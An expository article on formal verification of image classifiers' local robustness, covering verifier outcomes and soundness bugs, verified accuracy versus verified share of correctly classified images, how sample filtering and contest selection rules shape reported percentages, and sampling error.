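# Formal verification on small samples of correctly classified images: what the results guarantee and what they cost

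## What a verifier proves about an image

Formal verification of a neural network proves mathematically how the trained network behaves on every input in a given set, whereas testing tries only some of them. In image classification, the set usually consists of one image and all its slightly altered copies, and the program that attempts the proof is called a verifier. Each image needs its own proof, which may take seconds, hours or days, so researchers seldom run a verifier on a whole test set. They draw a sample, often about 100 images that the network already classifies correctly, and report the percentage for which the proof succeeded.

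### Local robustness

An image classifier is a function f that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, describe changes to an image, some almost invisible to the eye, that make a network answer wrongly. Local robustness is the absence of such changes near a given image. The perturbation radius, ε, fixes what "near" means: it is the largest change allowed to any pixel. For an image a with correct class y, the network is locally robust if

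f_y(x) − f_i(x) > 0 for every other class i, and for every x with |x_j − a_j| ≤ ε at each pixel j.

The margin is the smallest of these score differences, and verification means proving that it stays above zero. Some authors instead require that x receive the same class as a, whether or not that class is correct. For a correctly classified image, the two definitions are equivalent.

A handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With ε = 0.1, a grey pixel of 0.5 may take any value from 0.4 to 0.6, and all 784 pixels may change at once, independently of each other. The results look like slightly grainy copies of the same 7. Even if each pixel could take only its lowest or highest allowed value, there would be 2^784 copies, or about 10^236. That is too many to test one by one, so a proof has to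 cover the whole box of allowed pixel values at once.

### Three outcomes

A verifier works on one instance at a time, consisting of a network, an image, a perturbation radius and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) also reports results by instance for the latest round of the yearly contest for these programs. An instance is "verified" if the verifier proves local robustness, "falsified" if it finds a counterexample (an image within the radius that the network misclassifies), and "unresolved" if it does neither within the time limit.

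A verifier solves an instance by either proving that the network is robust on that instance or finding a counterexample, so a high count of solved instances may reflect a fragile network. On one set of 180 image instances in the 2026 contest, the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, solved 152, proving robustness in 25 and finding counterexamples in 127.

A sound verifier reports robustness only where it holds. A complete verifier would settle every instance if it had unlimited time and memory, but it may not do so within a practical time limit. Incomplete verifiers are usually sound too, but they may stop without an answer however long they are allowed to run. An attack searches quickly for a counterexample, typically by following the network's gradients towards a wrong answer. Finding one settles the instance, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once on the image found. A failed attack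 doesn't prove robustness, because the search may have missed a counterexample.

### Branch and bound

The activation functions inside the network make these proofs difficult. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Without such units, the network would be one linear function, and finding the lowest margin over a box would be easy.

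Most leading complete verifiers handle the ReLUs by branch and bound. *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* (Kaulen, König and Hoos, 2025) describes the method step by step. The verifier usually tries a quick attack, because a counterexample would end the run at once. It also carries the box of allowed pixel values through the network layer by layer, which takes little computation and gives limits that each unit's input cannot exceed. These limits are often wider than the true range. If they still put the margin above zero, the proof is complete.

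The same limits determine which ReLU units are linear over the whole box. A unit whose input stays positive returns that input unchanged, and a unit whose input stays negative always returns 0. A unit whose input can take either sign is called unstable. If the bounds don't settle the instance, the verifier picks an unstable unit and splits the instance in two, with the unit's input at or above zero in one part and at or below zero in the other. The unit is linear in each part, which tightens the bounds. The verifier computes new bounds for both parts, drops any part where the margin is provably positive, and splits the rest again. A part with no unstable units left is a linear program that standard software can solve exactly, so the method is complete for ReLU networks.

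A toy example shows the gain from a tighter bound. Let t be the change to a single pixel, measured in units of ε so that it runs from −1 to 1, and let the margin be 1.5 − ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t). Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so the crudest bound on the margin is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, and the proof fails. This bound is too loose because it lets both ReLUs equal 1 at once, which is impossible for any single t. Splitting on the sign of t gives a margin of 1.5 − t for t ≥ 0 and 1.5 + t for t ≤ 0, which is at least 0.5 in both cases. Linear bounds give the same result here without a split. The lines (1 + t)/2 and (1 − t)/2 lie on or above the two ReLUs and always add up to 1, so the margin is at least 0.5. Much of the work on α,β-CROWN has gone into tightening linear bounds of this kind.

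Each unstable unit has two states, so k of them have 2^k combinations. Ten units can produce 1,024 parts, twenty can produce over a million, and fifty can produce about 10^15. A verifier has to check all 2^k parts only if it must split on every unit along every path. Usually it discards a part early, along with all the smaller parts that further splitting would have produced.

Splitting helps more on some instances than on others. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 contest, runs an attack and computes bounds that take little compute, but never splits. On the 180 image instances mentioned above, it verified 21, nearly as many as the winner's 25. On 60 others, which their proposer chose to range from easy to very hard, it verified none, while α,β-CROWN verified 27.

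### The worst case and the usual case

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three terms each. It converts any such list into a network and a target output range, so that some input produces an output in that range exactly when the list has a solution. So unless P = NP, no verifier can settle every instance in time polynomial in the network's size.

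That result describes the hardest instances. A given image may need fewer than 2^k parts, and it does not establish the difficulty of instances from trained networks and real pictures. Katz and colleagues remarked that performance in practice "can be quite reasonable". They proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, despite some 10^90 possible combinations, because their program could ignore many of the units. Run times on those networks originally ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three verifiers solved all 186 instances of that benchmark with a limit of 116 seconds each.

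For images, the best evidence on ordinary instances comes from full test sets. Ladner and colleagues report a run of α,β-CROWN on six networks, with 10,000 images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 instances, about 5%, with rates for individual networks from 1.3% to 14.3%. These rates are low partly because the networks were trained with a method meant to make proofs easier, and partly because the totals include misclassified images, which are their own counterexamples and need no search. The network with the highest rate classified 8,537 images correctly, and the verifier timed out on nearly 17% of those.

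### One proof per image

A verifier's bounds hold only inside the box around one image. Different units are unstable around another image, so the verifier has to start again and can reuse almost nothing from the first proof.

With a limit of 600 seconds per instance, a test set of 10,000 images could take up to 6,000,000 seconds, or 69 days, on one machine that handles one instance at a time. A sample of 100 images would take at most 60,000 seconds, or just under 17 hours. Many instances finish in seconds (a later section looks at how the times vary), but in the run on six networks, the timeouts alone used almost 35 days of running time and gave no answer.

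Testing more networks, radii or verifiers multiplies the computing time. König and colleagues compared several verifiers on 79 networks and used roughly one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time. VNN-COMP limits the total time allowed for one benchmark to six hours, enough for 100 images at 3.6 minutes each. Any conclusion about the other 9,900 images has to be inferred statistically from the 100 proofs.

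### What a proof leaves out

A proof at one radius also covers every smaller radius, because the smaller box lies inside the larger one, but it does not cover larger radii. A counterexample found at radius ε is also a counterexample at every larger radius, though the network may still be robust at a smaller one.

König and colleagues list contrast, brightness, scaling and rotation among the changes that verification of small pixel differences does not cover. Shifting the handwritten 7 sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, a change of 1.0 when the proof covers changes of only up to 0.1, although any reader would see the same digit. Researchers can verify robustness to some of these changes, but each needs a separate verification instance, and the range covered can be tiny. One VNN-COMP benchmark on indoor scenes covers camera movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

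Even when a verifier's method is sound, bugs in its code can produce false proofs. These are hard to catch because nobody knows the right answer on difficult instances. In the 2023 contest, a verifier called Marabou reported proofs for a whole benchmark on which no participant had found a counterexample, and those results later turned out to be unsound.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) supplied the missing answers by planting counterexamples. They trained small networks to misclassify one chosen point in the box around an input, by a narrow margin, and to resist attacks everywhere else in the box. They discarded any instance whose counterexample a strong attack could still find, which left 206 instances across 26 networks. A verifier that reports any of these as verified is wrong. The benchmark also includes instances without planted counterexamples, so that developers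 cannot assume that every instance has one.

Three of the four verifiers tested reported false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, in one of the two modes tested, both "verified" all nine planted instances of a network with average pooling, a layer that averages small patches of the image. The cause was a bug in the library that both programs use to compute bounds. The library gave wrong bounds without warning when the averaging window did not move by exactly its own width. The developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between verifiers that share code is therefore weak confirmation. The 2023 version of Marabou "verified" 29 of 30 planted instances on three other networks, and the cause remains unknown. No verifier reported a false proof on the plain convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks.

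Rounding can also stop a proof from holding for the running program. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases in exact arithmetic. In the usual 32-bit format, however, it returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and slightly less at an x slightly above 15, so a proof that it never decreases would not apply to the program. Checking the program code directly would avoid this problem, but the eight general software verifiers tested in the paper gave correct verdicts on an average of only 11% of 912 pieces of neural network code, and incorrect verdicts on 3%.

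Rounding matters most when a counterexample lies close to the boundary between two classes, as the planted ones do. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report results on a version of SoundnessBench with a hidden counterexample in each of its 50 instances. α,β-CROWN falsified all 50, while two other verifiers, NeuralSAT and CORA, reported 12 and 18 as verified. Those 30 proofs scored as correct when the organisers required a replayed counterexample to produce an exact violation, but as wrong when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth. The organisers had found that the same counterexample could succeed on one machine and fail on another. For 2026 they fixed a single reference set-up for the replay, and a counterexample that works only within a tolerance no longer counts against another verifier's proof.

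In the main track of that contest, the winner, α,β-CROWN, had one result marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, against 3,164 solved instances, while NeuralSAT had 94 against 2,637. These counts include only the errors that the organisers' checks could detect. At α,β-CROWN's rate, a sample of 100 images would rarely contain a false proof. But errors are not spread randomly, because a single bug like the pooling fault can invalidate every proof for a network.

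## Why misclassified images are left out, and what the reported percentage then means

Researchers usually discard the images that the network misclassifies before running a verifier. A misclassified image is its own counterexample at every perturbation radius, so a proof attempt can add nothing. Finding these images takes one pass through the network per image, which usually takes seconds for a test set of 10,000 small images.

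The bigger loss from verifying a misclassified image is its place in the sample, since the run itself is often short. If a network misclassifies 30 of 100 sampled images, only 70 of the runs can add anything to what the correctness check already showed.

The filter also excludes proofs that are valid but misleading. If the property only requires the predicted class to stay the same, whether or not it is correct, a verifier could prove that a network classifies a handwritten 7 and every slightly altered copy of it as a 1. Without the filter, that proof would count as a success.

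### Two percentages from the same proofs

Authors can divide the number of proofs by either of two totals. Verified accuracy is the share of all images, misclassified ones included, that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. The verified share of correct images leaves the misclassified ones out of the total. Suppose a set has T images, of which the network classifies C correctly and the verifier proves V robust. Then the accuracy is A = C/T, the verified share is p = V/C, and

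V/T = (C/T) × (V/C), so verified accuracy = A × p.

ResNet 2B, one of the networks that Kaulen and colleagues verified in their work on stopping runs early, shows the difference. It is a small network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and it classified 703 of the first 1,000 test images correctly. Suppose a verifier proved local robustness for 500 of those 703 (an invented figure). The verified share would be 500/703, or 71.1%, and the verified accuracy would be 500/1,000, or 50.0%. Converting one figure to the other requires the network's accuracy, 70.3%.

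The gap between verified accuracy, measured over all test images, and the verified share, measured over only the correctly classified ones, is small for accurate networks and large for inaccurate ones. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared methods of certified training, which produce networks that are easier to verify. One of its MNIST networks had an accuracy of 99.16% and a verified accuracy of 98.52% at ε = 0.1, so its verified share was 99.4%. On TinyImageNet, a harder collection with 200 classes, its best network had an accuracy of 35.97% and a verified accuracy of 27.73%, so its verified share was 77.1%.

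Authors don't always use the same term for the same percentage. Mao and colleagues use "certified accuracy" for the percentage of the whole dataset. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) note that "robust accuracy" usually covers all inputs but that some authors ignore the misclassified ones, as they themselves do when they read robust accuracy off their plots. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) divides by the whole dataset and treats the result as a lower bound on the true share of robust inputs, since a verifier may fail to prove that a robust input is robust. For the same reason, the verified share of correctly classified images is a lower bound on the share of those images that are robust.

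### Less sampling error for the same number of runs

The filter also makes estimates from a sample more precise. Researchers check correctness on the whole test set, so they know A exactly and have to estimate only p.

Take a random sample of m images, of which about Am are correct, and run the verifier only on those. One way to estimate verified accuracy is to divide the number of proofs by m. Each sampled image is a success with probability Ap, so the variance of this estimate is Ap(1 − Ap)/m. A better way is to calculate the verified share among the Am correct images and multiply it by the known accuracy. The share has variance p(1 − p)/(Am), and multiplying an estimate by A multiplies its variance by A², which gives

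A² × p(1 − p)/(Am) = Ap(1 − p)/m.

This is lower than the first variance by A(1 − A)p²/m. The difference comes from random variation in the number of correctly classified images in the sample, and knowing A removes it.

With A = 0.7, p = 0.6 and 100 verifier runs, m is about 143. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, falls from 4.1 percentage points when dividing by m to 3.4. Dividing by m would take about 145 runs to reach 3.4. Running the verifier on 100 random images without filtering out the misclassified ones would give a standard error of 4.9 points, and it would take about 207 runs to reach 3.4.

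The saving is not always this large. The first variance is (1 − Ap)/(1 − p) times the second, which is 1.45 in this example. For a network with 98% accuracy and the same p, the ratio is only 1.03, so on MNIST the choice of estimate hardly matters. For a network with 70% accuracy and a verified share of 90%, it is 3.7. If the question concerns images beyond the test set, A has a sampling error of its own, but with 10,000 test images that error is less than half a point. (A later section turns standard errors into confidence intervals.)

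### When networks differ in accuracy

The filter makes networks harder to compare, because each network then has its own set of images. Bosman, Berger and colleagues took the first 100 MNIST test images and kept, for each of 12 networks, only those that the network classified correctly. This left all 100 images for one network, between 95 and 99 for ten others, and 76 for the weakest.

The 24 images missing from the weakest network's set are probably not a random selection. Mao and colleagues counted, for each of the 10,000 MNIST test images, how many of six networks they could verify at ε = 0.3. They found 452 images that failed on all six. Practically none would have done so if failures were independent across networks, which suggests that some images are hard for networks in general. A weak classifier that gets the hard images wrong is therefore scored mostly on easy ones.

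Leaving out misclassified images doesn't always make a weak classifier look good. In the study of 12 networks, the weakest also had the lowest average robustness on its own 76 images. The largest radius at which its robustness was proved averaged 0.027, against 0.034 to 0.068 for the other networks. How difficult an image is also depends partly on the network. When Bosman and colleagues compared these radii on the same test images, the average rank correlation between networks was 0.39, where 1 would mean that every network ranked the images identically.

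Still, the filter can reverse a ranking. The table below gives accuracy and verified accuracy for six networks that Mao and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, each with a different certified training method, and verified at ε = 2/255. The last column is verified accuracy divided by accuracy.

| Training method | Accuracy | Verified accuracy | Verified share of correct images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 81.7% |
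| STAPS | 77.05% | 64.21% | 83.3% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 81.7% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 61.27% | 82.3% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 84.5% |
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 83.0% |

MTL-IBP has the highest verified accuracy but one of the lowest verified shares, while CROWN-IBP is fifth by verified accuracy and first by verified share. Compared with CROWN-IBP, MTL-IBP classifies 11.2 percentage points more of the images correctly, and 7.3 points more are verified. The net gain in verified images is about 65% of the net gain in correctly classified images, well below CROWN-IBP's verified share of 84.5%, so MTL-IBP's share is lower. The effect is stronger at ε = 8/255, where IBP and MTL-IBP differ by only 0.13 points in verified accuracy but IBP's verified share is 7.5 points higher.

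Accuracy differences of this size are common among networks trained for robustness. With standard training, the same architecture reached 91.27% on CIFAR-10. In one comparison in *VanillaBench* (2026), robust models were on average 12 points less accurate on unaltered images than the best standard model, and the ten most robust were about 6 points less accurate.

A network can raise its verified share by misclassifying more images. In the ResNet 2B example, 203 correctly classified images have no proof. If the network misclassified all of those, its verified share would rise from 71.1% to 100%, while its verified accuracy would stay at 50.0%. Verified accuracy is therefore the safer main figure for choosing between networks.

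König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, treated a misclassified image the same as a counterexample when picking the most robust of 31 MNIST networks and the most robust of 27 CIFAR-10 networks. Each network was scored on the first 100 test images of its dataset, and only proofs raised the score. The drawback is that a low score may reflect poor accuracy, poor robustness or both.

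Reporting both percentages, or either one with the accuracy, separates these causes and needs no extra verifier runs. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists a missing accuracy figure for unaltered images among the flaws that can invalidate a robustness claim. Even when both percentages are reported, they may favour different networks, as they do in the table, and the verified shares still come from different images.

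Another remedy is to compare networks only on images that both classify correctly, as Bosman, Berger and colleagues did when calculating their correlations. Any difference in the results then comes from the networks, and the paired tests described in a later section apply. However, the sample is smaller. Based on their accuracies, the share of test images that the CROWN-IBP and MTL-IBP networks both classify correctly is between 46.4% and 67.6%, so a random sample of 100 would leave roughly 46 to 68 images. Adding more networks to the comparison can reduce that number further.

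The common set also leaves out every image that one network classifies correctly and the other doesn't, and the more accurate network's advantage lies in those images. The set depends on which networks are compared, so its percentages don't carry over to another study. It works best as a supplement to verified accuracy, for the narrower question of which network is more robust on images that both classify correctly.

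### Solved images are not all verified

Readers can also mistake a count of solved instances for a count of proofs. In the results table of the study that includes ResNet 2B, the column heading is "solved", but the caption describes the numbers as certified instances. α,β-CROWN solved 619 of the network's 703 correctly classified images, and a reader could easily take 619/703, or 88.1%, for the verified share. If 500 of the 619 were proofs (an invented figure), the other 119 would be counterexamples, 84 images would be unresolved, and the verified share would be 71.1%.

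Readers need to take the same care with scores from the 2025 verification contest, because Kaulen and colleagues report that a proof and a valid counterexample each earned 10 points.

Leaving misclassified images in the sample would inflate a solved count further. ResNet 2B misclassified 297 of the first 1,000 images, and including them would raise the solved rate from 88.1% to 91.6% with no additional proofs.

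Listing proofs and counterexamples separately keeps readers from mistaking every solved instance for a proof. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew 10 random MNIST images, used each one only for the networks that classified it correctly, and checked it at many radii. For one network they list 118 proofs, 26 counterexamples, 138 timeouts and one error, so 118 of the 144 solved instances were proofs. These numbers count instances at different radii, so they don't convert into a share of images.

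## How the images are drawn and filtered

Besides misclassified images, some studies remove images on which an attack succeeds or that a fast verifier can prove robust. Each removal changes which images the final percentage describes.

### The selection step by step

A hypothetical network classifies 8,000 of 10,000 test images correctly. A quick attack finds counterexamples for 2,400 of those (30%), and a fast incomplete verifier proves local robustness for another 4,000 (50%). Neither method settles the remaining 1,600 (20%), which are the hard images. The table shows the longest version of the selection process.

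| Step | Images left | What they represent |
|---|---|---|
| Take the test set | 10,000 | All test images |
| Drop misclassified images | 8,000 | Correctly classified images |
| Drop images that the attack breaks | 5,600 | Correctly classified images with no easily found counterexample |
| Drop images that the fast verifier proves | 1,600 | Hard images |
| Keep 100 at random | 100 | Hard images |

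The attack may have missed counterexamples for some of the 5,600 images that remain. An attack filter also removes every misclassified image, so a separate correctness check is unnecessary.

Researchers can also draw the images before filtering them. In their work on stopping runs early, Kaulen and colleagues took the first 1,000 test images and kept those that the network classified correctly, which left between 703 and 980 images depending on the network. Filtering first, or drawing until enough images pass, gives a sample of fixed size. If the draw is random, the order doesn't affect which images the sample represents.

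### What difficulty filters do to a percentage

Suppose a slower, complete verifier proves 50 of the final 100 images, or 50%. If the sample is representative, the verifier would prove 800 of the 1,600 hard images. Adding the 4,000 easy proofs gives 4,800 verified images, which is 60% of the 8,000 correctly classified images. The verified accuracy is 48%, because it counts all 10,000 images.

In general, let e be the share of correctly classified images that the fast verifier proves, h the share left after both filters, and s the score on the filtered sample. The verified share is then

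p = e + h × s, which here is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6.

Suppose the fast verifier proves only 10% of a second network's correctly classified images and the attack breaks 70%. The remaining 20% are again hard, and the slow verifier again proves half of them. The score on the filtered sample is still 50%, but the verified share of all correctly classified images is only 20%. A filtered score therefore doesn't measure how robust a network is unless e and h are published with it. Anyone who has filtered a whole test set already has both numbers.

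The filters are useful for comparing verifiers. If one verifier proves 50% of the hard images and another proves 60%, they differ by 10 images on a filtered sample of 100. A random sample of 100 correctly classified images would contain only about 20 hard ones, so the verifiers would differ by about 2 images.

Kaulen and colleagues used both kinds of sample, with the same 600-second limit. The first reflected the needs of a user who wants to assess a network and excluded only misclassified images. α,β-CROWN solved 4,151 of those 4,519 instances (92%). For the second, they generated 500 instances for each of six benchmarks with VNN-COMP's scripts, which apply criteria such as correct classification and resistance to attacks. α,β-CROWN solved 1,634 of those 3,000 instances (54%). The filters explain only part of the drop, because the networks also differed, and where a benchmark offered several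 networks or radii, Kaulen and colleagues chose the ones with the most timeouts in VNN-COMP.

Excluding only the attackable images raises the share of candidates that a verifier proves. *FocusBranch* (2026) presents a verifier for changes limited by the number of altered pixels. The paper excludes images with a known counterexample from its candidates for proof. Across all networks and limits, the verifier proved 2,799 of 3,189 candidates (87.8%). For one network, with up to six altered pixels, it proved 29 of 46 candidates (63%). Those 46 candidates came from 100 images, so the proofs cover 29% of those images.

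Both filters depend on the tools available when they are applied, so filtered sets become outdated as fast verifiers get better. One stated purpose of SuperSimple, the minimal entry in the 2026 contest, is to reveal benchmarks that have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between modern verifiers.

Developers can also construct hard instances instead of searching for them among natural images. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) describes a generator that can produce any number of instances whose correct answer is known in advance. When the radius was 0.999 times the largest radius at which robustness holds, several verifiers wrongly reported counterexamples. Results on such instances apply only to the verifiers, because the instances don't represent any collection of images.

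### Sample sizes in published studies

König and colleagues found in 2024 that the field had no agreed evaluation protocol, and that authors often created benchmarks only to evaluate their own method. As a result, sample sizes have varied, even within a single paper.

In *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, an early example, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) tested the verifier Neurify on random samples of three sizes. For a self-driving network with over 10,000 ReLUs, they drew 10 images, so each proof adds 10 percentage points to the share verified. They allowed an hour per image and checked whether the steering angle stayed within 30 degrees of its original value. They compared Neurify with two older verifiers on 50 MNIST images at 20 minutes each, and measured the contribution of Neurify's components on 100 images at 10 minutes each.

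By 2022 the contest had settled on excluding misclassified images. According to König and colleagues, six of its 12 benchmarks that year tested the local robustness of image classifiers. All six used random subsets of images, filtered this way, and a range of perturbation radii.

Samples of about 100 remain common. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) used 100 problems for each of three CIFAR-10 networks, with a time limit of 1,000 seconds. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) checked the first 100 test images on each of 20 networks, with a time limit of five minutes. They chose that limit because α,β-CROWN solved few more instances after five minutes in the 2025 contest.

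The table lists the number of images per network, with the time limit in brackets.

| Study | Images per network | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2018 | 10 (3,600 s), 50 (1,200 s) or 100 (600 s) | Random |
| Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025 | 76 to 100 | First 100, minus misclassified |
| Kaulen and colleagues, 2025, user sample | 703 to 980 (600 s) | First 1,000, minus misclassified |
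| Kaulen and colleagues, 2025, contest sample | 500 (600 s) | Contest scripts and filters |
| VNN-COMP 2025 and 2026, vision transformers | 100 (100 s) | Random, minus attackable and easily proved |
| VNN-COMP 2025 and 2026, CIFAR-100 | 100 (100 s) | Random, minus easily proved |
| VNN-COMP 2025 and 2026, traffic signs | 3 (480 s), each at five radii | Random |
| VNN-COMP 2026, certified training | 10 (360 s on average) | Random within four bands of running time |
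| Le and Cao, 2026 | 100 (300 s) | First 100 |
| *FocusBranch*, 2026 | Up to 100 (mostly 1,800 s) | Minus images with a known counterexample |

Le and Cao do not mention filtering out misclassified images, and their definition of robustness requires only that the network's answer stay the same. Half of their networks classify images of the surface of Mars by whether they show frost, and are about 84% accurate. Around 16 of the 100 images are therefore probably misclassified but could still count as verified.

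### How the contest composes its image sets

In VNN-COMP, whoever proposes a benchmark chooses its images, so the selection rules differ between benchmarks. The developers of the competing verifiers then vote on the proposals, and a benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the developers support it.

The vision transformer set has the strictest filters. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and relates them through a mechanism called attention, which is harder to bound than a ReLU. The set's two networks classify about 60% and 62% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. According to the 2025 contest report by Kaulen and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team first ran an attack with 1,000 random starts of 100 steps each, at ε = 1/255, and removed every image for which it found a counterexample. The team also removed the images that a basic version of CROWN, the fast bounding method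 on which α,β-CROWN is built, could already verify. It then kept 100 random images for each network from the rest.

The report does not say how many images each filter removed, so readers cannot convert a score on this set into the share of all drawn images that were verified. The set is also a weak test of soundness, as the team warns, because almost no image in it has a known counterexample.

For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the same team removed the images that CROWN could prove but kept some with counterexamples, about 18% of the set, to help expose unsound verifiers. Even a perfect verifier could therefore verify at most about 82% of the images. Both networks had been trained with CROWN, which tends to produce networks that CROWN can verify, so the filter removes the images on which that training succeeded. The TinyImageNet set has a similar filter, with 200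 random images for one network.

The traffic sign set is much smaller. Its proposers drew three random images for each of three networks from a German collection with 43 classes. They checked each image at five radii, for a total of 45 instances, and set a limit of 480 seconds per instance to stay within the contest's six-hour cap. These instances contain far less information than 45 separate images would, because the result at one radius often determines the result at others. With only three images, a network's verified share at any one radius can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

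The 2026 contest kept these selection rules. Ladner and colleagues list three changes, none of which concerns the choice of images: a new file format for properties, stricter checking of counterexamples, and the release of the evaluation software.

One new benchmark instead selected images by how long α,β-CROWN ran on them, using the run over six networks with 10,000 images each. For each network, its proposer sorted the images into four bands: up to 10 seconds, 10 to 100 seconds, 100 to 1,000 seconds, and timeouts. The proposer then drew two images from each of the first two bands and three from each of the last two.

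Timeouts make up 30% of this benchmark, compared with about 5% of the full run. The distortion also varies by network. One CIFAR-10 network had only 132 timeouts, so each of those images had a 1 in 44 chance of being selected, compared with an average of about 1 in 1,410 for the others. For the network with 1,433 timeouts, the chances were about 1 in 478 for timeouts and an average of 1 in 1,224 for the others. A raw percentage over the 60 instances therefore doesn't estimate the percentage over the test sets. Weighting each band's result by its share of the images could correct this, but that requires the size of every band, and Ladner and colleagues give only the number of timeouts.

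The benchmark also puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage, since 18 of the 60 instances were included because α,β-CROWN failed on them with its standard settings. Another verifier may solve some of those easily, while instances that only α,β-CROWN can solve quickly are under-represented. The same problem arises whenever images are selected using one of the verifiers being compared.

### Random draws and the first N images

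If a sample is the first N images of a test set, anyone with the dataset can reproduce it without extra files, and studies that use such samples can be compared image by image. For example, the first 1,000 MNIST images that Kaulen and colleagues used include the 100 that Bosman, Berger and colleagues started from.

The usual formulas for sampling error assume a random sample, and the first N images are not one. How much this matters depends on how the dataset's compilers ordered the images. If they sorted them by class, the first 100 might all show the same kind of object. MNIST's compilers warned that the first 5,000 test images are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, because the two halves come from different sources. A sample of the first 100 or 1,000 lies entirely within the easier half, so its verified share probably overstates the share for the full test set.

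Le and Cao's experiment shows that how networks compare can depend heavily on which images come first. They trained ten networks on MNIST and ten on the Mars pictures, changing only the random seed. For each network they counted the proofs among the first 50 images and among the next 50. On MNIST the two counts had a correlation of at least 0.966 at every radius, so a network that did well on the first half also did well on the second. On the Mars pictures the correlation fell as low as 0.311, so the best network on one half could easily be mediocre on the other.

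This is probably because the MNIST networks differed far more from one another. The standard deviation of their verified percentages reached 28.9 points, compared with 4.9 to 11.8 for the Mars networks. A random sample of 50 images has a standard error of about 7 points when the verified share is near 50%, so chance could explain much of the reordering on the Mars pictures.

When the sample is fixed, developers can also keep adjusting a network or verifier until it does well on those particular images. Suppose ten training settings each have a true verified share of 60%. If their results on 100 images varied independently, the best of the ten would score about 67.5% on average, by chance. Results on the same images tend to rise and fall together, which makes this gain smaller, but the top score would still belong to the setting that happened to suit those images.

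Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, measured this kind of inflation on CIFAR-10. They tuned the settings of certified training methods once on the test set, which they describe as common practice, and once on a random fifth of the training set. They then verified both groups of networks on the test set. The networks tuned on the test set always gave better combinations of accuracy and verified accuracy, and they concluded that earlier evaluations had substantially overestimated performance. Part of the gap may be due to less training data, if the fifth set aside for tuning was not used for training. The comparison also used a full test set, and chance affects results more in a sample of 100 images.

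Developers can tune their verifiers to a random sample just as easily if everyone reuses it. To reduce this risk, VNN-COMP asks proposers to supply a program that generates instances from a random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. In 2025 participants also had to fix their verifiers' parameters before the organisers released the final test sets. Developers still know the networks in advance, and König and colleagues point out that they can adapt their verifiers to those networks.

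A published seed gives an individual study most of the benefits of both methods. The draw is random, so the formulas for sampling error apply, and other researchers can repeat it exactly. Because different software versions can turn the same seed into different samples, authors should also publish the positions of the chosen images in the test set. They should fix the seed before running the verifier so that they can't try several and report the one with the most favorable results.

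Fresh seeds make results harder to compare over time, because a higher score may come from easier images. Ladner and colleagues' ideas for future contests include benchmarks for tracking progress from year to year and less tuning of verifiers. These two aims call for different samples, so a contest would need a fixed public sample for tracking progress and a new one, drawn after all settings are final, for the reported percentage.

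## What proofs about a sample say about images that were not checked

Suppose a researcher draws 100 random images from those that a network classifies correctly. A verifier proves local robustness for 60 of them and finds counterexamples for the other 40. Every image is resolved, so 60% is both the verified share and the robust share of the sample. (A later section covers samples with unresolved images.) A reader could draw four conclusions from this result, each stronger than the last.

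| Conclusion | Support | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| These 60 images are robust | Proof | A sound verifier with no bug that affects these instances |
| About 60% of the correctly classified test images are robust | Statistical | Also a random sample of those images |
| About 60% of the images that the network classifies correctly in future will be robust | Statistical | Also future images from the same distribution as the test set |
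| The network is robust | None | A proof for every possible input, which no useful classifier can have |

The 60 proofs hold however the researcher chose the images, but the statistical conclusions rest entirely on how the researcher drew the sample.

### The binomial model

Let p be the robust share of all correctly classified test images. If the researcher draws n of them at random, each has probability p of being robust, and the number of verified images, v, follows the binomial distribution:

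P(v) = n! / (v! (n − v)!) × p^v × (1 − p)^(n − v).

The observed share, p̂ = v/n, varies from sample to sample with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.6 and n = 100, this is 4.9 percentage points. Nearly three in four such samples would contain between 55 and 65 verified images.

The statistical model assumes that images are drawn independently and at random. The first 100 images of a test set don't meet that condition, and an image checked at five radii counts as only one draw.

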